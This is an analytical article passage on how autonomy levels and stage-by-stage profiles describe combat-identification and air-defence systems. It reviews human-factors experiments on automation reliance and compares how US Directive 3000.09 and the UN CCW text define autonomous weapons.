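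The average also depends on how the analyst divides the task. If case B's observe stage is split into three subtasks, each at level 6 and each given the same weight as the decision, the average rises from 4 to about 4.7, even though the battery and its crew haven't changed.

The working group knew that an average can mislead. A vehicle that perceives poorly can't support complex tactics, however good its tactical software is, so the group would use the lower of the two scores. The same reasoning fits an engagement in which a machine identifies targets badly but fires reliably. But this reasoning relies on reading the levels as measures of ability. In case B, the decide level is 1 because the designers left the choice to a person, so it would be odd to call that the system's weak point.

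An appendix to the framework tests the idea of using one number for all three axes. Each axis gets a score from 0 to 3, and the sum gives a level from 0 to 9, with level 10 reserved for the ultimate goal. A level 6 could describe a vehicle with middling independence on a middling mission in a middling environment (2 + 2 + 2), or one that a human steers by remote control through a very complex mission in a very difficult environment (3 + 3 + 0).

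Huang and colleagues offered this sum as a hypothesis. It assumes that every step on the three scales carries the same weight. They left open whether such totals are useful and called a single index an over-simplification. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) omits some of this caution, describing the 0-to-3 scoring as the way the overall ALFUS level "is obtained". The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), for testing small drones underground and indoors, calculates a combined score but also reports one for each axis. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) reproduces a NIST table that describes the three axes and lets users define the overall levels.

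Measuring the share of mission time during which a human interacts with the machine, which ALFUS includes, avoids the weighting problem because percentages of time can properly be averaged, but it is a poor guide to control. If an officer spends one second of an hour's watch approving a shot, the interaction time is about 0.03%. That would make the system almost independent of people, although it can't fire without the officer. The NIST table links human approval of decisions with an interaction time of 36% to 65%, so this system fits the middle of the scale if judged by the officer's role and the top if judged by interaction time.

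### When one number loses nothing

A single number fully describes the four stages if they all have the same level and everyone knows that they do. "Level 4" then means (4, 4, 4, 4), and the highest level, the lowest level and any sensible average are all 4. Only eight of the 4,096 possible profiles have the same level at every stage, and none of the four cases is among them.

One number also works if a system has a fixed list of numbered modes and each mode dominates the one below it. Suppose an air-defence system offered only the arrangements in cases A, B and C, as modes 1, 2 and 3. An officer who had learned the three profiles could tell the level of every stage from the mode number. A higher number would always mean more automation at some stage and less at none. PACT's six contracts are meant to work in much the same way.

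Such a list can contain at most 29 profiles, because there are only 28 single steps between (1, 1, 1, 1) and (8, 8, 8, 8). Adding one mode can also break the order. If the same system gained a mode like case D, designers could still call it mode 4, but the 4 would only be a name, because an officer who moved from mode 3 to mode 4 would take back the identification and the choice of target but give up the power to stop the missile after launch.

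The mode number also has to change whenever the arrangement does, which Patriot's "automatic" setting failed to do before the second shootdown of 2003.

One number is enough when the question concerns one stage. A rule that no weapon may launch without a human's approval limits the act level for launching to 3. Cases A and B meet this limit and case C doesn't, and checking this doesn't require the other three levels. Case D has an act level of 1 for the launch and 8 for the flight. The checker must use the 1, because using the 8 would wrongly fail a weapon that fires only when a soldier pulls the trigger.

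## What experiments show about the stage that is automated

A single autonomy level leaves out little that matters in practice if people perform equally well whichever stage of a task the machine helps with. Researchers have tested this since at least 1990 by giving people help at different stages of the same task, making some of the help wrong, and measuring how much performance suffers.

### Help with identifying and help with deciding

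*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) used a simulated air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group received only status information (the aid's estimate of what each aircraft was), another received only a recommendation about whether to engage, and a third received both. All three kinds of help were useful when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance fell least in the group with only status information, so adding a recommendation made the aid's errors more harmful.

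Status information helps with orienting, and a recommendation helps with deciding. If status information counts as advice, PACT would put both aids at assisted level 2, because the machine advises and the human chooses and acts. The two aids would then share a level for the whole task, even though a wrong answer does more damage with one than with the other. Sheridan's list can separate them only if status information without a recommendation counts as no help at all.

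*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a similar pattern among pilots in a flight simulator. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 approaches in which they met icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. Both displays improved the pilots' flying when the information was correct, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing.

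Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable, but a wrong status display also left pilots worse off than no display.

The comparison also depends on how often the aid is right. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people picked the most dangerous enemy target and matched it with a friendly unit that could attack it. One aid organised the information, and three others helped with the choice to different degrees. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. At 80%, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with the three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, performance suffered with both kinds of aid.

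A likely reason is that people stop checking a recommendation that is usually right, while users of the information aid still have to work out an answer. If so, which stage is automated matters more when the aid is more reliable, and armies are more likely to buy reliable aids.

These three experiments suggest that automating later stages is riskier, but an Australian experiment published in 2025 complicates this. In it, 192 people did a simulated air traffic control task with one or both of two aids. The first highlighted pairs of aircraft that might collide, and people had to separate them. The second separated the aircraft by itself. Each person experienced one automation failure.

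When only the aid that separated aircraft failed, people who also had correct highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlights, and fewer of them missed the failure. But when people had only the highlights and the highlights failed, the share who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher than among people who had only the separation aid. People seem to have looked at what was highlighted and neglected the rest of the screen.

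A reliable aid at the orient stage can help a crew catch a machine's bad decision, but a faulty one can hide it. The latter happened to the crew that shot down the Tornado, because the computer's label was wrong from the start. Neither a single level for the whole task nor a stage profile would show which stage was failing, but the profile would show at which stages a machine was supplying the answer.

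The timing of help can also matter. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two ways of helping 32 professional pilots choose an airport when they had to divert. In one, the software recommended an airport and the pilots worked backwards to check whether it was a good choice. In the other, the software helped them assess the surrounding airports earlier. This continuous help let pilots reason forwards and think further beyond the system's limits, though the effect didn't always hold. Combined with recommendations, it also led to faster decisions. Similarly, a crew could receive information about a track throughout its approach or a recommendation at the end. The same person would choose and fire in both cases.

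### Reliance on an identification aid

Several Canadian experiments tested an aid much like the one in case A, with the interrogator on a soldier's rifle and the transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. Defence R&D Canada ran the project with a University of Toronto team under Greg Jamieson, and Bryant (2009) summarises it in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

The team used signal detection theory to tell whether people relied on the aid too much or too little. The theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well they tell enemies from friends) from their response bias (how readily they fire). Researchers calculate both from the rates at which the person shoots enemies and friends. They can then compare the person's bias with the best possible bias for that aid.

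How strongly a soldier should be biased toward treating an "unknown" as an enemy depends on how many friends the aid can identify. Suppose a soldier meets 100 enemies and 100 friends, and 75 of the friends have working transponders. The aid labels the 100 enemies and the other 25 friends "unknown", so 80% of the unknowns are enemies. If only 50 friends have working transponders, the unknowns include 50 friends, and the share of enemies drops to 67%.

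For an unknown target, the best threshold for firing is

β = (friends among unknowns / enemies among unknowns) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy).

The soldier should fire if what he sees is at least β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If both mistakes are equally bad, β is 0.25 with the better transponders and 0.5 with the worse ones. At 0.25, he should fire even if what he sees is up to four times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, β rises to 1 and 2, respectively.

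The interrogator works the same way in both versions of the example, with a stage profile of (2, 3, 1, 1). But the soldier should want twice as much evidence before firing when fewer friends have working transponders. Even a full profile therefore leaves out how often "unknown" means "enemy", which he needs to know.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people adjust in this way. Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The experimenters told half of them how reliable the aid was, and those participants adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than the others.

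According to Bryant, people found it difficult to estimate the aid's reliability for themselves. Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. But their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to how much they relied on it. An instructor who only asks trainees how accurate they think an aid is could therefore misjudge how they will use it.

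The team's next experiment varied how soldiers activated the aid and how it gave its answer. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance. A third experiment tested ways of showing reliability on the display, which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson developed in a 2011 paper, *Beyond Identity*. A graphic that degraded as reliability fell made people better at telling friends from enemies. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability information with the identification instead of showing them separately.

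Knowing about an aid's weakness doesn't always help people compensate for it. In other infantry simulations, an IFF aid and a display of friendly positions helped people about equally. A ten-second delay in updating the positions made the display much less useful, whether or not people knew about the delay. A soldier who knows that the map is ten seconds old still can't see where friendly soldiers are now.

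### Degree of automation

Such experiments are hard to compare because they automate different things. Human factors researchers use a single ordering, the degree of automation, which rises when a machine does a higher level of work within a stage or when automation moves to a later stage. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, used this ordering to combine the results of 18 experiments.

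As the degree of automation rose, people performed better while the automation worked, and their workload tended to fall, though that pattern was weaker. But they performed worse when the automation failed, and they had lower situation awareness, meaning they understood less of what was happening around them. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the benefits and drawbacks trade off directly, so designers can't get the full benefits without the drawbacks by choosing what to automate.

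They also found that the harm was most likely when automation moved from helping to analyze information to helping to select an action. This is the boundary between orienting and deciding in the OODA loop, and it matches the difference between the status and command displays in the icing experiment.

In the combat identification cases, moving from B to C crosses this boundary because the machine starts ranking targets. But the human also goes from approving shots to vetoing them, so if a crew did worse in C than in B, the result wouldn't show which change caused the drop.

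The boundary also makes the meaning of "hostile" more important, because the rules of engagement affect which side of the boundary the label falls on. A commander could therefore move a crew into the riskier arrangement by changing the rules, without changing the machine.

The meta-analysis used "degree of automation" only to order the conditions within each experiment. As Jamieson and Skraaning explain in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, it ranked each experiment's conditions from the lowest degree to the highest. It also ranked the results, treating two conditions as different only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, then ranged from 1 if performance always improved with degree to −1 if it always got worse.

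For example, suppose an experiment has three conditions. The one with the lowest degree of automation produces significantly better performance than the other two, which don't differ significantly from each other. Of the three possible pairs, two go against automation and one is a tie, so

tau = −2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.816.

The result would be the same whether performance fell by two percentage points or by 40. The gap between automation ranks can also vary. One experiment might compare manual work with a status display, and another a command display with full automation, but both would rank their conditions 1 and 2.

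The degree of automation therefore can't serve as a whole-task level. It can't put an air-defence battery and a cockpit display from another experiment on the same scale, and it can't rank cases B and D, where neither profile dominates the other.

### The dispute over levels

David Kaber opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* with an article on the weaknesses of models of types and levels of automation. According to EE World, he noted objections that some levels should not be used at all, that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they don't address the right design question. Jamieson and Skraaning, who replied to him, report that he was also concerned that results were inconsistent across experiments.

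Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed. He considered them handy and thought researchers should not discard them without a replacement.

Christopher Wickens, a co-author of both the 2000 model and the meta-analysis, defended stages and levels in the same exchange. The best evidence for his position is the meta-analysis, which found a common pattern across different kinds of work even though individual experiments had conflicting results. It also identified a specific boundary that designers could watch for.

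Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that this evidence applied to complex work. They drew on 20 years of realistic simulator studies of process control, in which models of this kind had done little to predict performance. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had included anyone other than students. They set out the results of those four beside an experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear power plant operators worked in a full-scale simulator. The main values of tau were:

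| Participants | Normal performance | Performance after a return to manual control | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their speciality, in a drone simulator | −0.816 | No result | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 | No result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial pilots in the icing experiment | 1 | No result | No result |
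| Licensed nuclear power plant operators | 0 | No result | 1 |

These results hardly match the general pattern. Only the commercial pilots performed better in normal conditions as the degree of automation rose, and none of the groups lost situation awareness. The nuclear operators' awareness appears to have improved, and the effect was large. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may help designers of simple work, but object that it doesn't warn readers against applying its results to complex work.

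The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. A zero means that an experiment found no statistically significant trend, and experiments with small groups of professionals often miss real differences. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the ranking method is valid, which also weakens their own table.

The column for a return to manual control has only one result, from the air traffic controllers. The table therefore provides very little evidence on whether experts cope worse after highly automated systems fail, which is half of the claimed trade-off. In a later reply, Wickens and his co-authors accepted that the nuclear experiment showed no effect of the degree of automation, but denied that it was a proper test of the trade-off.

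The table also omits the result most relevant to combat identification. It lists the icing experiment only under normal performance, leaving out that pilots did worse with a wrong command display than with a wrong status display. When an aid stops working and its screen goes blank, the crew knows it has to take over. The Patriot crew had no such cue, because its computer was working and wrongly showed a missile.

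Jamieson and Skraaning also describe people who tried to use levels at work and gave up. Several airlines had policies that arranged flight-deck automation in a simple hierarchy. They learned from experience that pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that have no natural order. The airlines then let pilots choose a suitable combination without assigning it a level. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

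The airlines' experience is strong evidence against assigning one autonomy level to a whole cockpit. It is less direct evidence against rating each stage separately, which Jamieson and Skraaning mention as an alternative. But they expect that approach to produce a separate description of every arrangement instead of general predictions that designers can use.

That objection matters more to a designer, who wants to know in advance how a crew will perform, than to an investigator, who wants to know what the machine was doing when the crew fired. The profile (6, 6, 1, 3) may predict the crew's performance poorly but can still describe correctly what the machine was doing. The experiments can show which differences between profiles are worth recording, even if they never produce a formula for human error.

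Others in the exchange doubted that anyone would find such a formula. EE World quotes Sheridan as arguing that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable. John Lee, another commentator, thought asking who does what might not be enough for many systems. In the Canadian experiments, how much people should rely on an aid depended on its reliability as well as its job, which supports Lee's point.

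### From the laboratory to a combat crew

Wrong advice about what to do can cause more harm than wrong information about the situation. Experiments on aircraft identification, targeting and icing found this, and the icing experiment used trained pilots. This is the finding most likely to apply to combat identification, and it is a good reason to record help with orienting separately from help with deciding. The size of the difference probably won't be the same in combat identification, since it changed with the aid's reliability even within one laboratory task.

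Wrong help from automation is a problem for experts too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation, but that their performance dropped significantly when it was imperfect. They performed slightly worse with an aid that tended to miss conflicts than with one that gave false alarms, though the evidence for this was weak. A designer of a combat aid shouldn't favor false alarms over misses on this basis, because a false alarm about an aircraft can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly one.

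Status information is useful partly because people can check it against other evidence, such as a radar picture and a camera image. An officer who sees only a red symbol has nothing to check it against, so "this is a missile" and "fire at this" may lead to the same action, and the status display would lose most of its advantage. The laboratory comparison therefore applies best to crews that have independent evidence and time to examine it.

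Aids also fail far more often in the laboratory than they should in service. In the targeting experiment, they were wrong in 20% or 40% of cases, so participants had plenty of chances to learn that the aids could fail. A crew in service might work for months without seeing a wrong label, so it would have little practice in spotting one and good reason to trust the next label. If the targeting result extends to very reliable aids, the stage that is automated could matter even more for such a crew, but an experiment with aids that were at most 80% reliable can't establish that.

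A crew's expectations can also affect its decisions before any aid helps. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were hostile. Telling them to expect a general threat made them more likely to report people as hostile, but not significantly better at finding those who were. They also mistook slightly more of the friendly and neutral people for enemies. A machine's automation level at each stage would be the same with or without that briefing.

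Bryant's team found that preparation, such as learning about the enemy, the terrain and the local culture, was a main contributor to successful identification. The technical aids available at the time did not help with preparation. They mostly supported monitoring and, to a smaller extent, taking action. Because preparation comes before the engagement, a profile that starts when a sensor detects something leaves it out, even though preparation affects how well a soldier can judge what an aid reports.

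*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes two tactical map designs that show users how uncertain an AI system is about a target's identity. One shows the uncertainty in a label, and the other reveals it when the user hovers over a dot. The paper also describes a simulation that pauses at decision points so that researchers can assess what users understand. Both designs concern the orient stage, and a rater might give them the same autonomy level even if busy users read the label but never hovered over the dot.

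*Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) found that performance generally improved with higher automation and higher reliability, and that people tended to prefer less automation when reliability was low. That preference is sensible but helps only if people can tell that an aid has become unreliable, which the Canadian participants found hard.

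Adaptive automation changes the division of work during a task in response to changing conditions. Van Tuijn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Richardson and colleagues as an overview of the field. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Her studies came from settings relevant to industry, where a worker can often stop a machine to find out what changed. The findings may not carry over to air defence, where a crew may have a minute to decide.

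A test with real crews would be more informative than further comparisons with students, but it is hard to arrange. Bryant's team had to drop a planned field trial of its models of how soldiers identify targets. Exercises are held to train people, and their organisers were reluctant to change them enough for a controlled comparison. The team considered a large exercise in Florida in July 2008, but it offered no direct way to measure the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who were central to identifying targets, were helping to run the exercise and so provided no data.

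## How weapon definitions specify autonomy by function

Governments can't wait for better experiments before deciding which weapon designs require special approval and which weapons a treaty would cover. The main definitions of autonomous weapons name particular functions, chiefly selecting and engaging a target, instead of using a level of autonomy. A weapon counts as autonomous if it can perform those functions without a person.

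### Selecting and engaging a target

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target or specific group of targets for engagement. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person stop an engagement but can begin one without anyone's approval.

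A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. As long as the operator keeps that control, the weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. It can therefore have high levels of automation at several OODA stages and still be semi-autonomous.

The operator's choice has to be fairly specific. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. If an officer sends a missile after four tanks that a drone has found, the officer has selected the targets, but if the officer sends the same missile to destroy any tank of that model in a valley, the missile selects them. The missile's autonomy level for the act step is the same in both cases.

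According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 definitions still seem to apply.

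### The four cases under the directive

Under those definitions, the four combat identification cases come out like this:

| Case | Who or what selects the target | What makes the weapon fire | Category | Act level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The operator | The operator fires it | Not autonomous | 1 |
| B | The human, from tracks that the machine has labelled | The human approves | Semi-autonomous | 3 |
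| C | The machine | The veto window ends without a veto | Autonomous, operator-supervised | 4 |
| D | The human | The soldier fires it, and the missile homes by itself | Semi-autonomous | 8 |

Case A is also semi-autonomous if the interrogator counts as part of the weapon, because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets. The table's classifications are interpretations of the directive's text, and there are few official rulings to check them against. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

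Case D has the highest act level of the four but isn't autonomous in the directive's sense, while case C is autonomous with an act level of only 4, so no cut-off on the act level could separate the autonomous cases from the rest. Classing a weapon as autonomous when the level of the launch alone is above 3 would sort all four cases correctly. But that rule would misclassify a weapon that chooses when to fire at an aircraft that an officer has selected. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous, even though it launches without requesting approval, perhaps at act level 6.

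A cut-off on the decide level also fails, even though it would separate C, at level 5, from the other three cases, at level 1. If the machine in case B also ranked the targets and gave its reasons, and the officer picked one from the list, the decide level would rise to 5, but the officer would still be selecting the target. No single stage level shows whether the machine both selects and engages the target, which is what counts.

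Selection also spans the orient and decide steps, because the directive defines it as identification "for engagement". When standing orders require firing at anything labelled hostile, the machine comes close to selecting the target even in case B.

Case D's category depends partly on how the soldier uses the missile. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. Those procedures guard against the seeker finding an aircraft that nobody selected, which Hawley thinks happened when an interceptor's seeker found the Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

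The directive also classifies weapons by their capabilities rather than their current use. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs special approval. Patriot has modes like cases B and C, so it would count as autonomous even while its crew was approving every shot. Classifying a weapon at a particular moment requires applying the same test to the mode in use.

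Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend an occupied base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. A weapon like case C would probably be exempt if it defended an occupied base but would need approval if it searched for targets over enemy territory, even though its profile would be (6, 6, 5, 4) in both roles.

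### The word "identify" in the UN text

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the functions a weapon needs to select and engage targets "critical functions". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat the ICRC and American definitions as versions of one standard view. They say that anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines have met this standard definition for decades, although the Pentagon's directive does not cover mines.

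States have found it harder to agree on a list of functions. As of March 2026, international bodies had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main talks take place in a UN Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS). In 2025 its chair proposed a text about weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks for campaigners, reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that whether to add "identify" was among the most disputed questions. The draft of 18 December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), included all three verbs.

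A longer list of functions makes the definition narrower, because a weapon has to perform every one without a person. Suppose officers identify each aircraft, and a machine then chooses which enemy aircraft to shoot and fires. This is an autonomous weapon under the American definition because nobody selected the target, but it may not be one under the UN wording because people did the identifying. In the American text, selection includes identification for engagement, which avoids the problem.

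Under the December draft, a weapon is not excluded from the definition just because a human set the parameters of its target. For example, engineers gave Patriot its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, but under this rule they would not count as having identified the Tornado that matched those criteria.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the agreed wording covers systems that can, without intervention by their operator, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people, so the phrase doesn't separate weapons built to kill from those built to destroy equipment. Case C fits the wording if its targets have crews, but cases A, B and D don't, because a human selects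 the target.

The agreement is fairly weak. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a suggestion from the chair on the defining paragraph dated 31 August, four days before the group adopted the report. In August the ICRC (2026) called the July draft of the paragraph workable and urged states not to weaken it. Turkey joined the consensus, but in its statement in the UN record it called the paragraph descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. It also held that references to human control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The report was due to go to a review conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

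### One level for several functions

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American defence analysts, pointed out in 2015 that people use "autonomy" for three different things: how much control a human keeps, how complex the machine is, and which function it performs by itself. These can vary independently. For example, nobody controls a landmine once it is armed, even though it is a very simple machine, while complex software that recognises aircraft may only label them on a screen. Lundgren and Wood quote Scharre and Horowitz's advice to think about "autonomous functions" instead of calling a whole vehicle or system autonomous.

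The Defense Science Board made a similar case against levels in its 2012 report, which Shneiderman quotes. A computer may handle some functions while a human keeps others, so a system can be at more than one level at once. The board wanted designers to state which functions go to people and which to computers, and to let that division change between mission phases. This is a strong objection to giving a whole aircraft one level. It is weaker against PACT, which rates each task separately, because it then applies only when functions within one task are at different levels, as in case B.

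Lundgren and Wood keep autonomy levels but attach them to functions. Their base definition covers machine-based weapons that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. They include the condition about working properly because a strict reading of "can" would exclude broken weapons from any rules on autonomous ones. Users add details to suit their purpose. One version of the template describes a weapon "with autonomy of level n" in functions x, y and z, and the user explains the scale and lists the functions. Lundgren and Wood suggest drawing the list from the OODA loop or the military's find-to-assess sequence.

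The template has a single n, although Lundgren and Wood introduce it by saying that a system's autonomy may differ between functions. On NASA's scale, the machine in case C is at level 6 for identifying aircraft, 5 for ranking them as targets and 4 for firing, so no single n is right for all three. The obvious fix is to give each function its own n, which turns the template into a profile.

The rest of the sentence already requires every function on the list to run without human input at the time. That is the point that matters most to a regulator, so one could argue that a single n is enough for all of them, but it also means that n adds little. It could still record whether the human has a veto or hears about the action afterwards, though that may well differ between functions too.

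The user's list of functions also needs care, because in this version it replaces "identify, select, and engage". If a user lists only tracking, the weapon in case B fits a definition headed "autonomous weapon systems", even though it fails the base definition.

Lundgren and Wood explain more persuasively why the function matters as much as the level. They think a machine that tracks a target a human has identified raises far fewer concerns than one that finds a target by itself and hands the tracking to a human. Both arrangements automate one function and leave the other to a person, so counting automated functions would rate them equal. But if the machine misidentifies the target, the mistake affects everything the human does next.

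### When the label settles the outcome

All of these definitions exclude case B because a human selects the target. Yet a human who can rely only on the machine's label may contribute little to that choice. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) takes up Boyd's claim that orientation shapes how people decide and act, and expects a machine's analysis to become increasingly hard to distinguish from a human's judgment. If that is right, the machine can determine the outcome at the orient stage even though a human formally decides. The experiments on reliance partly support this argument, since people often followed aids that were usually right.

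One reply is that responsibility still belongs to the person who makes the choice. The Department of Defense directive includes the ethical principle that personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Lundgren and Wood go further, holding that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a morally or legally relevant sense. If the law treated the label as the decision, an officer could blame the software for a shot he was free to refuse.

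That is a good reason to keep the human choice in the definition, but it doesn't make the choice better informed. Responsibility in the directive's sense also covers the people who develop and deploy a system. This fits the Tornado shootdown better, because the RAF Board's criticisms went well beyond the crew.

The directive addresses the orient stage through its design requirements. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform, and the technology and its data sources must be transparent and explainable to the relevant personnel. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The two air-defence posts described at the start are in the same category, but the one that shows only a red symbol might well fail the requirements.

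These rules cover only weapon systems. If software identifies a building as a target and an officer then orders a separate aircraft to bomb it, the software may fall outside the directive. Much of the current debate is about such decision-support systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* proposes a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would tighten the existing categories because, it says, people routinely confuse them.

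The CSIS proposal would bring the orient stage under the rules for weapons and so answer much of the objection. It would also need a limit, because almost every military sensor contributes to the choice of targets. The rules might reasonably cover software that picks out individual targets to strike and exclude software that only shows what is there, though case B's "hostile" label would be hard to classify.

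The choice affects what a contract permits. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. If "fully autonomous" means selecting and engaging targets without a person, such a clause would still allow software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. This kind of use has caused concern over Israel's war in Gaza, where, according to AP, American technology helped track targets and the number of civilians killed soared. AP reports fears, rather than evidence, that the tools contributed to those deaths.

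Oversight of these tools is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Ten projects may not be typical, and some were at an early stage. But an identification aid can become less accurate when an enemy changes its equipment or tactics, while its legal category and autonomy level would stay the same.
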